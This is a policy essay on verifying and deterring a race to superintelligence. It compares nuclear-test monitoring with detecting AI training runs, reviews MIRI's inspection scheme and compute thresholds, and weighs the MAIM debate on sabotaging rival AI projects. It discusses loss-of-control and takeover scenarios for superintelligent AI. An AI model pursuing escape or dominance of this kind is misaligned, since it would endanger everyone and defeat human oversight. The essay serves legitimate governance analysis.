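The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the 1996 test-ban treaty to take effect, monitors for unannounced explosions with a worldwide network of seismic and other stations. In October 2025 its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network would detect any nuclear test explosion anywhere. Four months later, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) specified that it can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

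The United States accuses China of testing a weapon at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, which China denies. A station in Kazakhstan recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart that day, far below the 500-tonne limit. An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Floyd said that nobody could assess the cause with confidence from these data alone, according to the National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no sign of a test in satellite images and concluded that any explosion must have been covert and decoupled.

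On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled test. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an on-site inspection in Namibia, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Governments have worked on detecting secret nuclear tests since 1958 and can now rule out tests above a certain size, but they still argue about individual smaller tremors six years after they occur.

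### What outsiders can see of AI training

Frontier training needs a great deal of equipment in one place, or in a few places with fast connections between them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, examined how well a rival could find that equipment. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measures data centres in H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for training. One H100 draws about 700 watts, similar to an average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Such a site needs substations and large power lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. A government could bury the power lines, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible to satellites.

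Sales records can also show roughly who has bought advanced chips, because so few companies are involved in making them. By MIRI's account, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only one company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. The records miss smuggled chips, however, and MIRI believes that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

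The table combines MIRI's estimates of visibility with the time a data centre of each size would need to train a model. The training times are based on the optimistic assumption that each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second.

| H100s or equivalent | Power for the chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Hard to hide |
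| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | 32 years | Probably not from outside |

A rule that covers only very large runs is much easier to check than one that also covers small runs. At 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, a government that wanted to finish a secret run within a few months would need at least 10,000 H100s, and intelligence services could probably find them. At 10^24 operations, 1,000 H100s could finish the run in 12 days. MIRI offers little direct evidence that spies can find a site with 10,000 chips, so the line between detectable and undetectable runs may lie elsewhere. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a data centre using the same power could finish a run sooner.

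Finding a data centre doesn't reveal its purpose. The same chips can train a new model, answer the public's questions, run a company's permitted research or analyse intelligence for a government. With the methods of 2025, training requires far more traffic between chips than answering questions does, but that traffic runs through cables inside the building, and a satellite's thermal image would show a hot roof in either case.

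A developer could also split a training run among several companies or countries, each of which would see only its own part. Better algorithms are even harder to observe, because an engineer can think of one without using more electricity.

Incident notices are sometimes easier to check. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer, the victim can compare the notice with its own records, as Hugging Face could have done in July 2026. But those records cannot show whether the same agent entered other networks, and a foreign government has nothing to examine if an incident stays inside the developer's laboratory.

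### The observability objection

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China cannot watch each other's AI projects well enough to decide when to sabotage them. The commentary gives four reasons:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. New algorithms, new model designs and better use of data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had developed for considerably less than American companies spent on theirs.
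- Progress may come in bursts. A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's spies had understood what was happening.
- The work is spread over many companies and sites. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, and each adds people and buildings to watch.
- Watching closely requires spying, and a spy who can tell how far a project has got may also be able to steal it. Each side would then guard its work more closely, and might spread false information about it.

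These problems can cause both false alarms and missed threats. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design and learn of it only when China had already won.

The objection is strongest against a policy of sabotage, where acting on a wrong guess could start a war. A no-surprises rule would help with the first mistake, because China could announce the cloud service and Washington could compare the announcement with the buildings and the power supply. It would do very little about the second, because a rule about large training runs would not require anyone to announce a new algorithm.

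In 1949, aircraft filters gave Washington physical proof that Moscow had a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's essay, the first use of a superintelligent system will probably provide no such proof, and people may take some time to recognise what they have. A no-surprises rule for training runs would give a rival the date and size of a run, which it could partly check, but the rival would still have to guess whether the run had produced the superintelligent system it feared most.

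### MIRI's inspection scheme

MIRI's draft contains a detailed plan for closing these gaps. It is far stricter than anything Schmidt has proposed, because its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and declarations are only one part of it. Countries would have to declare:

- Every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would register their location, type and number within 120 days, along with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days.
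- Every planned transfer of AI chips, at least 14 days ahead.
- Every training run above 10^22 operations, before it starts. The developer would have to give inspectors access to all its code and training data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

The draft bans runs above 10^24 operations. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, it bans further training above 10^23. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the level that requires approval, and two years to reach the banned level. MIRI therefore lets owners keep smaller groups of chips outside the monitored sites.

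Inspectors could check that declarations are true by working inside data centres, installing tamper-proof cameras, and measuring power, heat and network traffic. They could also repeat part of a declared training run, starting from one saved copy of the model and using the data that came next, to see whether they arrived at the next saved copy.

Governments would check that declarations are complete by combining satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and interviews with engineers. They would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Inspectors could make at most 20 such visits a year in any one country, the number the United States wanted in 1960.

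A serious weakness of these inspections is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Both would be first members of the council that approves inspections, and the council would have to agree unanimously. The Soviet Union demanded much the same veto in the test-ban talks and later gave it up. Either country might hesitate to use the veto, since a refusal would look like guilt, but if it did refuse, its rival would learn nothing about the site.

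MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. In an early stage of its plan, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Each year they would also exchange confidential lists of their most consequential systems, including the hardware used and the location and capacity of the data centres. Bans and inspections would come later. The lists would make a rule like Schmidt's easier to check, because each government could use its own satellites to look for large data centres missing from the other's list.

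The fuller scheme has the same problem that Khrushchev had with inspectors, because foreign officials checking a single run would see the code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Daley considers a milder agreement in which the two countries would announce and monitor every run above a certain size without limiting what they build. Even then, he argues, a monitor could learn how fast a country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. AI would make this worse, because a rival could store apparently harmless records and extract more from them later with better models.

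Daley describes a circle in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts, and politicians use those doubts to demand more access, which makes the spying problem worse. He wants monitoring systems that confirm whether a country has complied without revealing anything else, and that let the inspected country see what the monitor has collected. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that the approach would work against a determined state.

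He also wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. The scientists who designed the test-ban network spent two decades on such work, and AI would need a much faster process. A small, harmless training run that technicians from both countries could watch would be a reasonable counterpart to the 1988 experiment. Like that experiment, it would test only what the two sides had declared.

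Speed also matters in monitoring. Daley points out that if a country discovers a secret training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

### How fast a compute threshold goes stale

Better training methods gradually make a compute threshold obsolete. MIRI's 2025 draft uses an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If a model needs C operations today, a model of the same ability would need, after t years,

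C / 3^t

A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year, 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 1.2 × 10^24 in four. Next year, a developer could therefore train a model as capable as those that exceed California's threshold now while staying well below it. In a little over two years, the compute needed to train such a model would also fall below the European threshold of 10^25.

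The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, so it may not match the pace in 2026. If the computation needed actually fell tenfold a year, it would drop from the American threshold to the European one in only a year. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the average rate.

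The estimate covers only training. The price of using a finished model falls partly for other reasons, such as cheaper chips, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a training threshold becomes outdated. Developers can also get better results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This requires no new training run, so no training threshold would detect it.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold to make up for better methods, and MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower it immediately for 30 days in an emergency. But a lower threshold brings smaller data centres under the rule. If the computing power needed falls threefold each year, then two years from now about 1,100 H100s could do what takes 10,000 today, and MIRI is not sure that anyone could find a site of that size from outside.

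## Can the threat of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

A government may threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project even if it cannot tell how advanced the project is. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, relies on such threats. Evidence from arguments, tabletop exercises and mathematical models, rather than experience, suggests that the threats could slow a race to superintelligence but probably would not stop a state determined to win.

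### Why a rival's project would alarm everyone

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes two dangers for any state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may become strong enough to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, the system may threaten everyone, including the people who built it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that other states would want to stop the project whichever outcome they expected, and would act rather than wait.

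The fear of domination makes sense only if one state can get far ahead. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how a small lead might grow. They expect an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. The first state to achieve this could speed up its research so much that its rivals never catch up. Its AI scientists might then invent weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence. The recursion would also make loss of control more likely, because people would supervise very little of the work.

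Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

A worried state could climb an escalation ladder. It might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are realistic because frontier AI depends on huge, expensive data centres, a fragile supply of chips and companies with lax security.

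The threat also applies to the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that an American crash programme would typically lead to extreme escalation, and names "omnicide", the death of everyone, as the worst foreseeable outcome.

Proposals to attack data centres are older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international halt to frontier AI development, with participating countries willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike (MIRI, *Refining MAIM*, 2025). His proposal used the threat to enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty because each state makes the threat on its own behalf.

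Its proponents do want more than bare threats, however. Hendrycks and Khoja list several measures that they think would make the standoff safer:

- States would make their escalation ladders clear, so that a rival could recognise an early step as a warning.
- They would tie threats of sabotage to specific national security interests.
- They would hold talks on which AI projects cross the line, and revise the answer as the technology changes.
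- They would not protect their own AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a drastic escalation.
- They would let others check what they were doing, for example by tracking the location of chips or allowing AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

The scheme depends on states leaving their own projects open to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to a race, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten each other's projects only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

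### How MAIM differs from MAD

A state can deter an attack by punishment, threatening so much harm that even a successful attack would not be worth it, or by denial, making the attack unlikely to succeed. MAD relies on punishment, while MAIM relies mainly on denial, although the highest steps of its escalation ladder also include punishment.

The two schemes also differ in when the response comes. Under MAD, the victim retaliates after an attack, with the weapons that survive it. Under MAIM, one side watches the other's work towards superintelligence and sabotages the project once it judges the work too dangerous, before anyone can finish it.

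| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act that states want to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| What sets off the response | An attack that has begun | A judgement about a project's progress |
| What the response requires | Weapons that survive the attack | A project that rivals can still see and damage |
| What the response achieves | Revenge, after deterrence has failed | Delay, or the end of the project |
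| What better protection does | Calms both sides, because neither can disarm the other | Alarms rivals, because they lose the means to stop the project |

The last row shows the most important difference. Moving missiles onto submarines gives a government less reason to fire early in a crisis, while moving data centres under a mountain gives its rivals more reason to attack before the move is complete. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, therefore argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The nuclear peace, he writes, rested on neither side being able to launch a disarming first strike, whereas MAIM makes a kind of first strike standing policy.

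In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS name seven features that make nuclear retaliation almost certain. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line. The victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons would survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI lacks four of these features (the obvious line, the visibility, the known attacker and the shared understanding) and that the other three are in doubt.

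Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of a different scheme. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it does not need forces that survive a first strike. It also does not require identifying the saboteur, since a state may hesitate to start a project that somebody will probably wreck. They point out that MAD has kept the peace even though its assumptions have been strained, and they add that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

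The reply answers the point about retaliation, but attribution still poses a different problem. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to work as a warning. A developer whose training run fails may not know whether China, Russia or a programming error caused the failure, in which case it has not been warned. A state that wants its sabotage to be understood as a warning has to admit to it, which brings back the risk of retaliation.

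Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. In one respect this is a closer analogy than MAD, because the United States was trying to stop a project rather than an attack. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do.

The threat of sabotage is also less reliably mutual than the nuclear threat was in the Cold War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a standoff based on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and could damage them. States differ greatly in both abilities. Russia, which has little frontier AI of its own, could sabotage an American project without having a comparable one to lose.

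### Where would the red line be?

MIRI's essay tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. The opponent must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, others must be able to see when it crosses, and both sides must know where the line is.

Hendrycks has suggested one possible trigger for sabotage, which is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. If the automated research moved quickly, rivals might not have time to notice and respond. It might also have no clear beginning, because each new model takes over a little more of the research. A state could advance by such small steps that no single one seemed to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

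Moving the line back creates other problems. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, even if nobody designed it for that. Even a new model's developers may not know what it can do, and a foreign government would have to judge from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that NATO has not specified what a Russian jet would have to do before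 a member shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew no member ever would.

These examples show that a vague threat can deter an act that is plainly out of bounds, such as causing a nationwide blackout, which everybody would notice. But the step from automating most AI research to automating all of it may be hard to distinguish from ordinary work at a frontier company. Threats against a step that is so hard to identify could make a cautious government give up work that nobody meant to forbid, while a bolder government continued.

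The second difficulty with the red line is that *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to get rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI says a state could escape this circle by threatening targets unconnected with dangerous AI until the rival allows inspections. It calls this apparently unprecedented, and states have good reason to resist blackmail.

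Hendrycks and Khoja's account suggests a better solution to this circular problem. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and military hackers already prepare to disrupt them, so the threat can initially rely on what those agencies find. This works only if the spying is good enough, and AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, has published the objection that it would not be.

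MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier. States would forbid making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, and would threaten to attack anyone who did either. These activities are far easier to detect and stop than progress in automated research. But MIRI's proposal would forbid advanced AI development altogether, along with some of its benefits, whereas MAIM is meant to let states keep developing AI as long as nobody makes a bid for dominance.

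### Could sabotage stop a determined state?

Deterrence by denial works only if the opponent expects to fail. MIRI doubts that the threat of sabotage could create that expectation. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved copy. Attacks on the hardware would also be incomplete. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. AI chips are spread across many sites with different operators, who could switch off the power when they noticed an attack.

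MIRI also cites two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players acted out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. This is weak evidence, as MIRI admits, because there have been few such games and nobody knows whether their assumptions about sabotage are right.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had already criticised MAIM in their 2025 paper *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. He recalls them arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined state could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

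Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage would take time and money that the state could otherwise spend on research. Delaney also notes that a state might hesitate to use a model for military work if it suspected that a rival had tampered with it. Both points support the view that sabotage would slow a project, but not that it would stop one.

The RAND critics raise a more basic problem, which is that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack. It may therefore have little to lose by trying. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let V be what a state would gain by winning the race, and let L be how much worse off it would be after a wrecked project than if it had stopped voluntarily. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing is worth (1 − s) × V − s × L on average, and stopping is worth zero. The threat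 deters only when

s > V / (V + L)

If L is zero, as the RAND critics' argument implies, s, the chance that sabotage succeeds, would have to be 100%. If V is 10 and L is 1, because the state has wasted some money, s would have to be 91%. If wider attacks raised L to 10, 50% would be enough. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why MIRI thinks that MAIM would shift from denial towards punishment. Saboteurs who cannot make the project almost certain to fail would have to increase the state's losses by attacking other targets too.

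A state has another reason to keep racing if it believes that its rival will win whenever it drops out, because stopping is then worth less than zero. Suppose that the state would lose 10 from a rival's victory, both when it stops and when its own project fails. With L at 1, sabotage would then need a 95% chance of success to deter the state. This motive worries MIRI most, since a government that fears subjugation may accept risks it would normally refuse.

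The risk of losing control makes deterrence easier. In the earlier case where V is 10 and L is 1, suppose that a finished superintelligence has a one-in-four chance of escaping control, an outcome valued at −20. Winning the race is then worth only 2.5 on average, and sabotage with a 71% chance of success would deter it. If the chance of losing control were one in three, winning would be worth nothing on average and no threat would be necessary. However, the risk only affects a government's decision if the government believes in it, and such a government would already be easier to persuade.

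Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND critics with a more modest claim, that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races at all costs. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, could steer that state towards safer ones. If it ignored every warning and fortified its project, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could consider what to do next. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would actually continue in the face of such a response.

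This is a reasonable case that sabotage can slow a race, but making it means granting much of what critics say about deterrence. And if a rival fortifies its project and continues despite every lesser attack, a state still faces the hardest decision, which is whether to accept the rival's lead or go to war with a nuclear power.

### Attacking a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that a state could deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could further discourage sabotage by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, fortifying its data centres and concealing its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier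 than MAIM without clear agreements on red lines and escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this objection directly in their essay. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, so sabotage would be self-defence, and that people will come to accept this view. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. A change in opinion might well make sabotage easier to justify at home and abroad, but it would not necessarily make the victim less likely to retaliate. A commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article did accept that threatening all-out retaliation was a plausible, though destabilising, way to escape the scheme.

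*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, would move the United States some way in that direction. It recommends a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, and calls the lack of one a significant gap. The government would commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It would keep the detailed policy largely classified and publish a shorter statement that leaves adversaries partly uncertain. These penalties are much milder than nuclear retaliation, but they are still meant to discourage the attacks on which MAIM relies.

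Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them complacent about the dangers but also less likely to start a preventive war. They might change their minds abruptly if a rival's best AIs were clearly improving themselves at high speed. The paper notes that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis. If leaders ignored the option of sabotage for years and then threatened it in a panic, the threat would be a poor deterrent because the rival would have no time to adjust.

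### The danger of a hair trigger

The RAND critics also think MAIM would make war more likely. Neither side could be sure when the other's project had become dangerous, so each would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Mazarr quotes their conclusion that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten states, which might then attack early. A known escalation ladder that includes talks and inspections would at least give them steps to take before going to war.

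The strength of this reply depends on what states would do without MAIM. Rules for sabotage will probably help if states are going to sabotage each other anyway, but a doctrine of preparing for sabotage adds a danger if they are not. Mazarr's reading of the evidence suggests that, for now, they are not. American officials and company leaders assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

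Mazarr thinks the gradual view is also correct. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complicated for even a brilliant AI to master quickly, and people will still have to test its discoveries and manufacture its inventions. No country would then gain complete power over another in a single moment. Wildeford and Delaney add that China could steal the best American models, and that a country could probably protect enough of its nuclear weapons to retaliate even against a rival with better AI.

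The reply to Mazarr is that AI could speed up its own development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has imagined AI doing ten years' research in one year. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old rate. Such a gap could matter a great deal even if every step towards it was small. Argument alone can't settle the disagreement, because it depends on how fast AI research can go once people no longer do it, and how quickly a state could turn the results into military power.

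The disagreement leads to opposite advice. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in research, and hide, disperse and fortify its own AI systems so that no attack could cripple them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient, an idea drawn from the developments that stabilised the Cold War.

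A state cannot follow both this advice to fortify its data centres and MAIM's advice to leave them unfortified. Resilience looks wiser if countries stay close together in AI development, because it protects them from both sabotage and accidents. But if one country suddenly pulled ahead, its rivals would fear its well-hidden and well-defended projects.

The leading country could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests, as one option among several, that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing adversaries that it would not use superior AI to dominate them. It would only have to reduce their fear enough that war looked like the worse choice. Delaney thinks this would help only a little, because almost no promise can bind a country once it is too strong for anyone to resist. He mentions one possible exception, in which the country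 would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any replacement AI without this rule.

### What formal models add

MAD has a stable equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A state that launched a nuclear attack would only bring about its own destruction. Some people object that MAIM has no such equilibrium, because a superintelligence might bring its owner almost unlimited wealth and power. In the formula above, as V grows without limit, V / (V + L) approaches 1, and no ordinary penalty can deter a state that has any chance of success.

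The objection is correct that a race to superintelligence offers a huge prize and nuclear war doesn't. But a state that placed unlimited value on superintelligence would accept even the certain loss of most of its cities, a far worse penalty than sabotage, for any chance of success, and governments don't behave like that. MIRI notes that states, like people, are often averse to risk, and that a high chance of losing an enormous investment or starting a war might deter leaders even when a calculation favoured the gamble. MIRI also warns that uncertainty can make leaders reckless.

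A more careful model leads to a similarly gloomy result without infinite payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, treats the race as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse.

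Root's model supports the prediction by Hendrycks and his co-authors that rivals would turn to sabotage. It gives less support to their hope that the threat alone would deter a race, because both sides carry out the sabotage in Root's basic game, as they do in MIRI's tabletop exercises. The results are more encouraging only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others, which could create conditions for cooperation.

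*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), published in November, models countries that agree to hold back and check on each other. It concerns verified restraint rather than sabotage, but it bears on how good the checking has to be. Suppose that inspectors or spies would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month, and that a discovery is useful only within a window of w months. The chance of catching the cheat in time is

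1 − e^(−m × w)

For the country that is behind at the start, the window is 12 months. In the model, about 0.032 findings a month would be enough to deter it, or roughly one every two and a half years. That gives only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. The threshold can be this low because both countries gain from the agreement and have something to lose if it collapses. In the earlier formula for sabotage, a 32% chance would be about enough to deter a state that would lose twice as much from failure as it would gain from success.

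A deterrent can therefore work with fairly poor detection, contrary to what some critics of MAIM assume. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Monitors would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many, to cut that to 10%. The length of the window matters just as much, because halving it to six months doubles the number of monthly findings needed for deterrence. Faster AI progress would presumably shorten the window. Even a well-designed agreement does not guarantee cooperation, because the model also has an equilibrium in which both countries keep racing.

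### Is MAIM a forecast or advice?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use MAIM in two senses. One is a forecast that states will sabotage dangerous AI projects, or threaten to, because it will be in their interest. The other is advice that governments should prepare for this world and make it more stable. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime" and also tells the United States what it must make clear to rivals. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim they were supposed to assess.

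Delaney later separated the two and put numbers on the forecast. He considered the case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur, and gave three estimates:

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
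- If it does, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes, rising to 39% if each estimate is ten points higher and falling to 15% if each is ten points lower. Taken literally, the second step also leaves out MAIM's best case, in which the threat alone keeps the United States from racing and China never has to attack.

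Delaney's reasons are more informative than his total. China watches American AI closely and will probably notice a takeoff that lasts months or years. But influential experts in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders could misread what they see. They might also think sabotage is unnecessary because they expect to copy any American breakthrough soon. In Washington, giving way might look like weakness, although a president could present a slowdown as a response to America's own safety concerns. Delaney thinks the United States would accept a slowdown more readily if China agreed to one too.

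Someone could accept the forecast but reject the advice. A person who thinks nuclear war is by far the worst danger may want less sabotage even if it is likely, while someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly escape control may want more, even at some risk of war. Delaney shows that supporters of MAIM and supporters of an American lead would adopt very different policies. Supporters of MAIM might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and choose not to use the strongest computer security. Supporters of an American lead would do the opposite and also threaten severe retaliation.

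*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* takes a middle position. It considers a standoff based on sabotage a possible default and probably safer than an open arms race, but warns that countries in such a standoff could still build an AI that escaped their control. Delaney finds a few measures that would make sense to people on all sides, including better technical safety research and better ways for countries to check each other's AI projects. Any agreement to slow down would need those checks, with or without a threat of sabotage behind it.

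## Would advance notice calm a rival or invite an attack?

A government whose rivals want to stop its AI project has a reason to announce the project and a reason to hide it. The reason to announce it is that a secret test "could be detected and trigger a reaction", as Schmidt warned at the Nuclear Threat Initiative's forum in 2024, according to Jaworek. The reason to hide it is that a notice would give saboteurs some of the information they need. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt co-wrote a year later, expects sabotage to begin with espionage, because saboteurs have to know what to target before they can tamper with a rival's training data or spoil a training run.

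### When telling is safer than hiding

Let q be the chance that a rival finds a hidden project, c the chance that it attacks once it has found one, and n the chance that it attacks after receiving a notice. The rival can attack a hidden project only if it finds it first, so hiding carries a risk of q × c. Giving notice is safer only if

n < q × c

Suppose that c, the chance that the rival attacks if it discovers the project, is 60%. If the rival has an even chance of discovering the project, a notice makes the sender safer only if n, the chance of an attack after the notice, is below 30%, or half of c. If the chance of discovery is 90%, n only has to be below 54%, or nine-tenths of c. A notice never makes the sender safer if it alarms the rival as much as discovery would.

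Under the formula, the case for announcing is strongest for whatever is hardest to hide. By MIRI's estimates, a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide, so a government would risk little by disclosing it. A new algorithm leaves almost no trace, so a government that cared only about avoiding an attack would keep quiet about it.

These numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out other harms of disclosure, such as helping competitors or attracting spies. If those harms were a tenth as bad as an attack, the limit would fall from 30% to 20% in the first case and from 54% to 44% in the second. The formula also assumes that a rival never attacks on suspicion alone. If a rival that found nothing still had a 10% chance of attacking, hiding would carry a 35% risk of attack in the first case, and giving notice would look slightly better.

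Nobody knows the real value of c. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

### Why a missile test is different

Acton, McDonald and Vaddi give a current example of the mistake that launch notices prevent. China is developing an early-warning system that could let it launch its nuclear forces before an incoming strike destroyed them, and the system might misidentify an American test as a real attack. Notifying China of the test would give it little reason or opportunity to strike, since the missile will be gone within the hour and the United States has many more.

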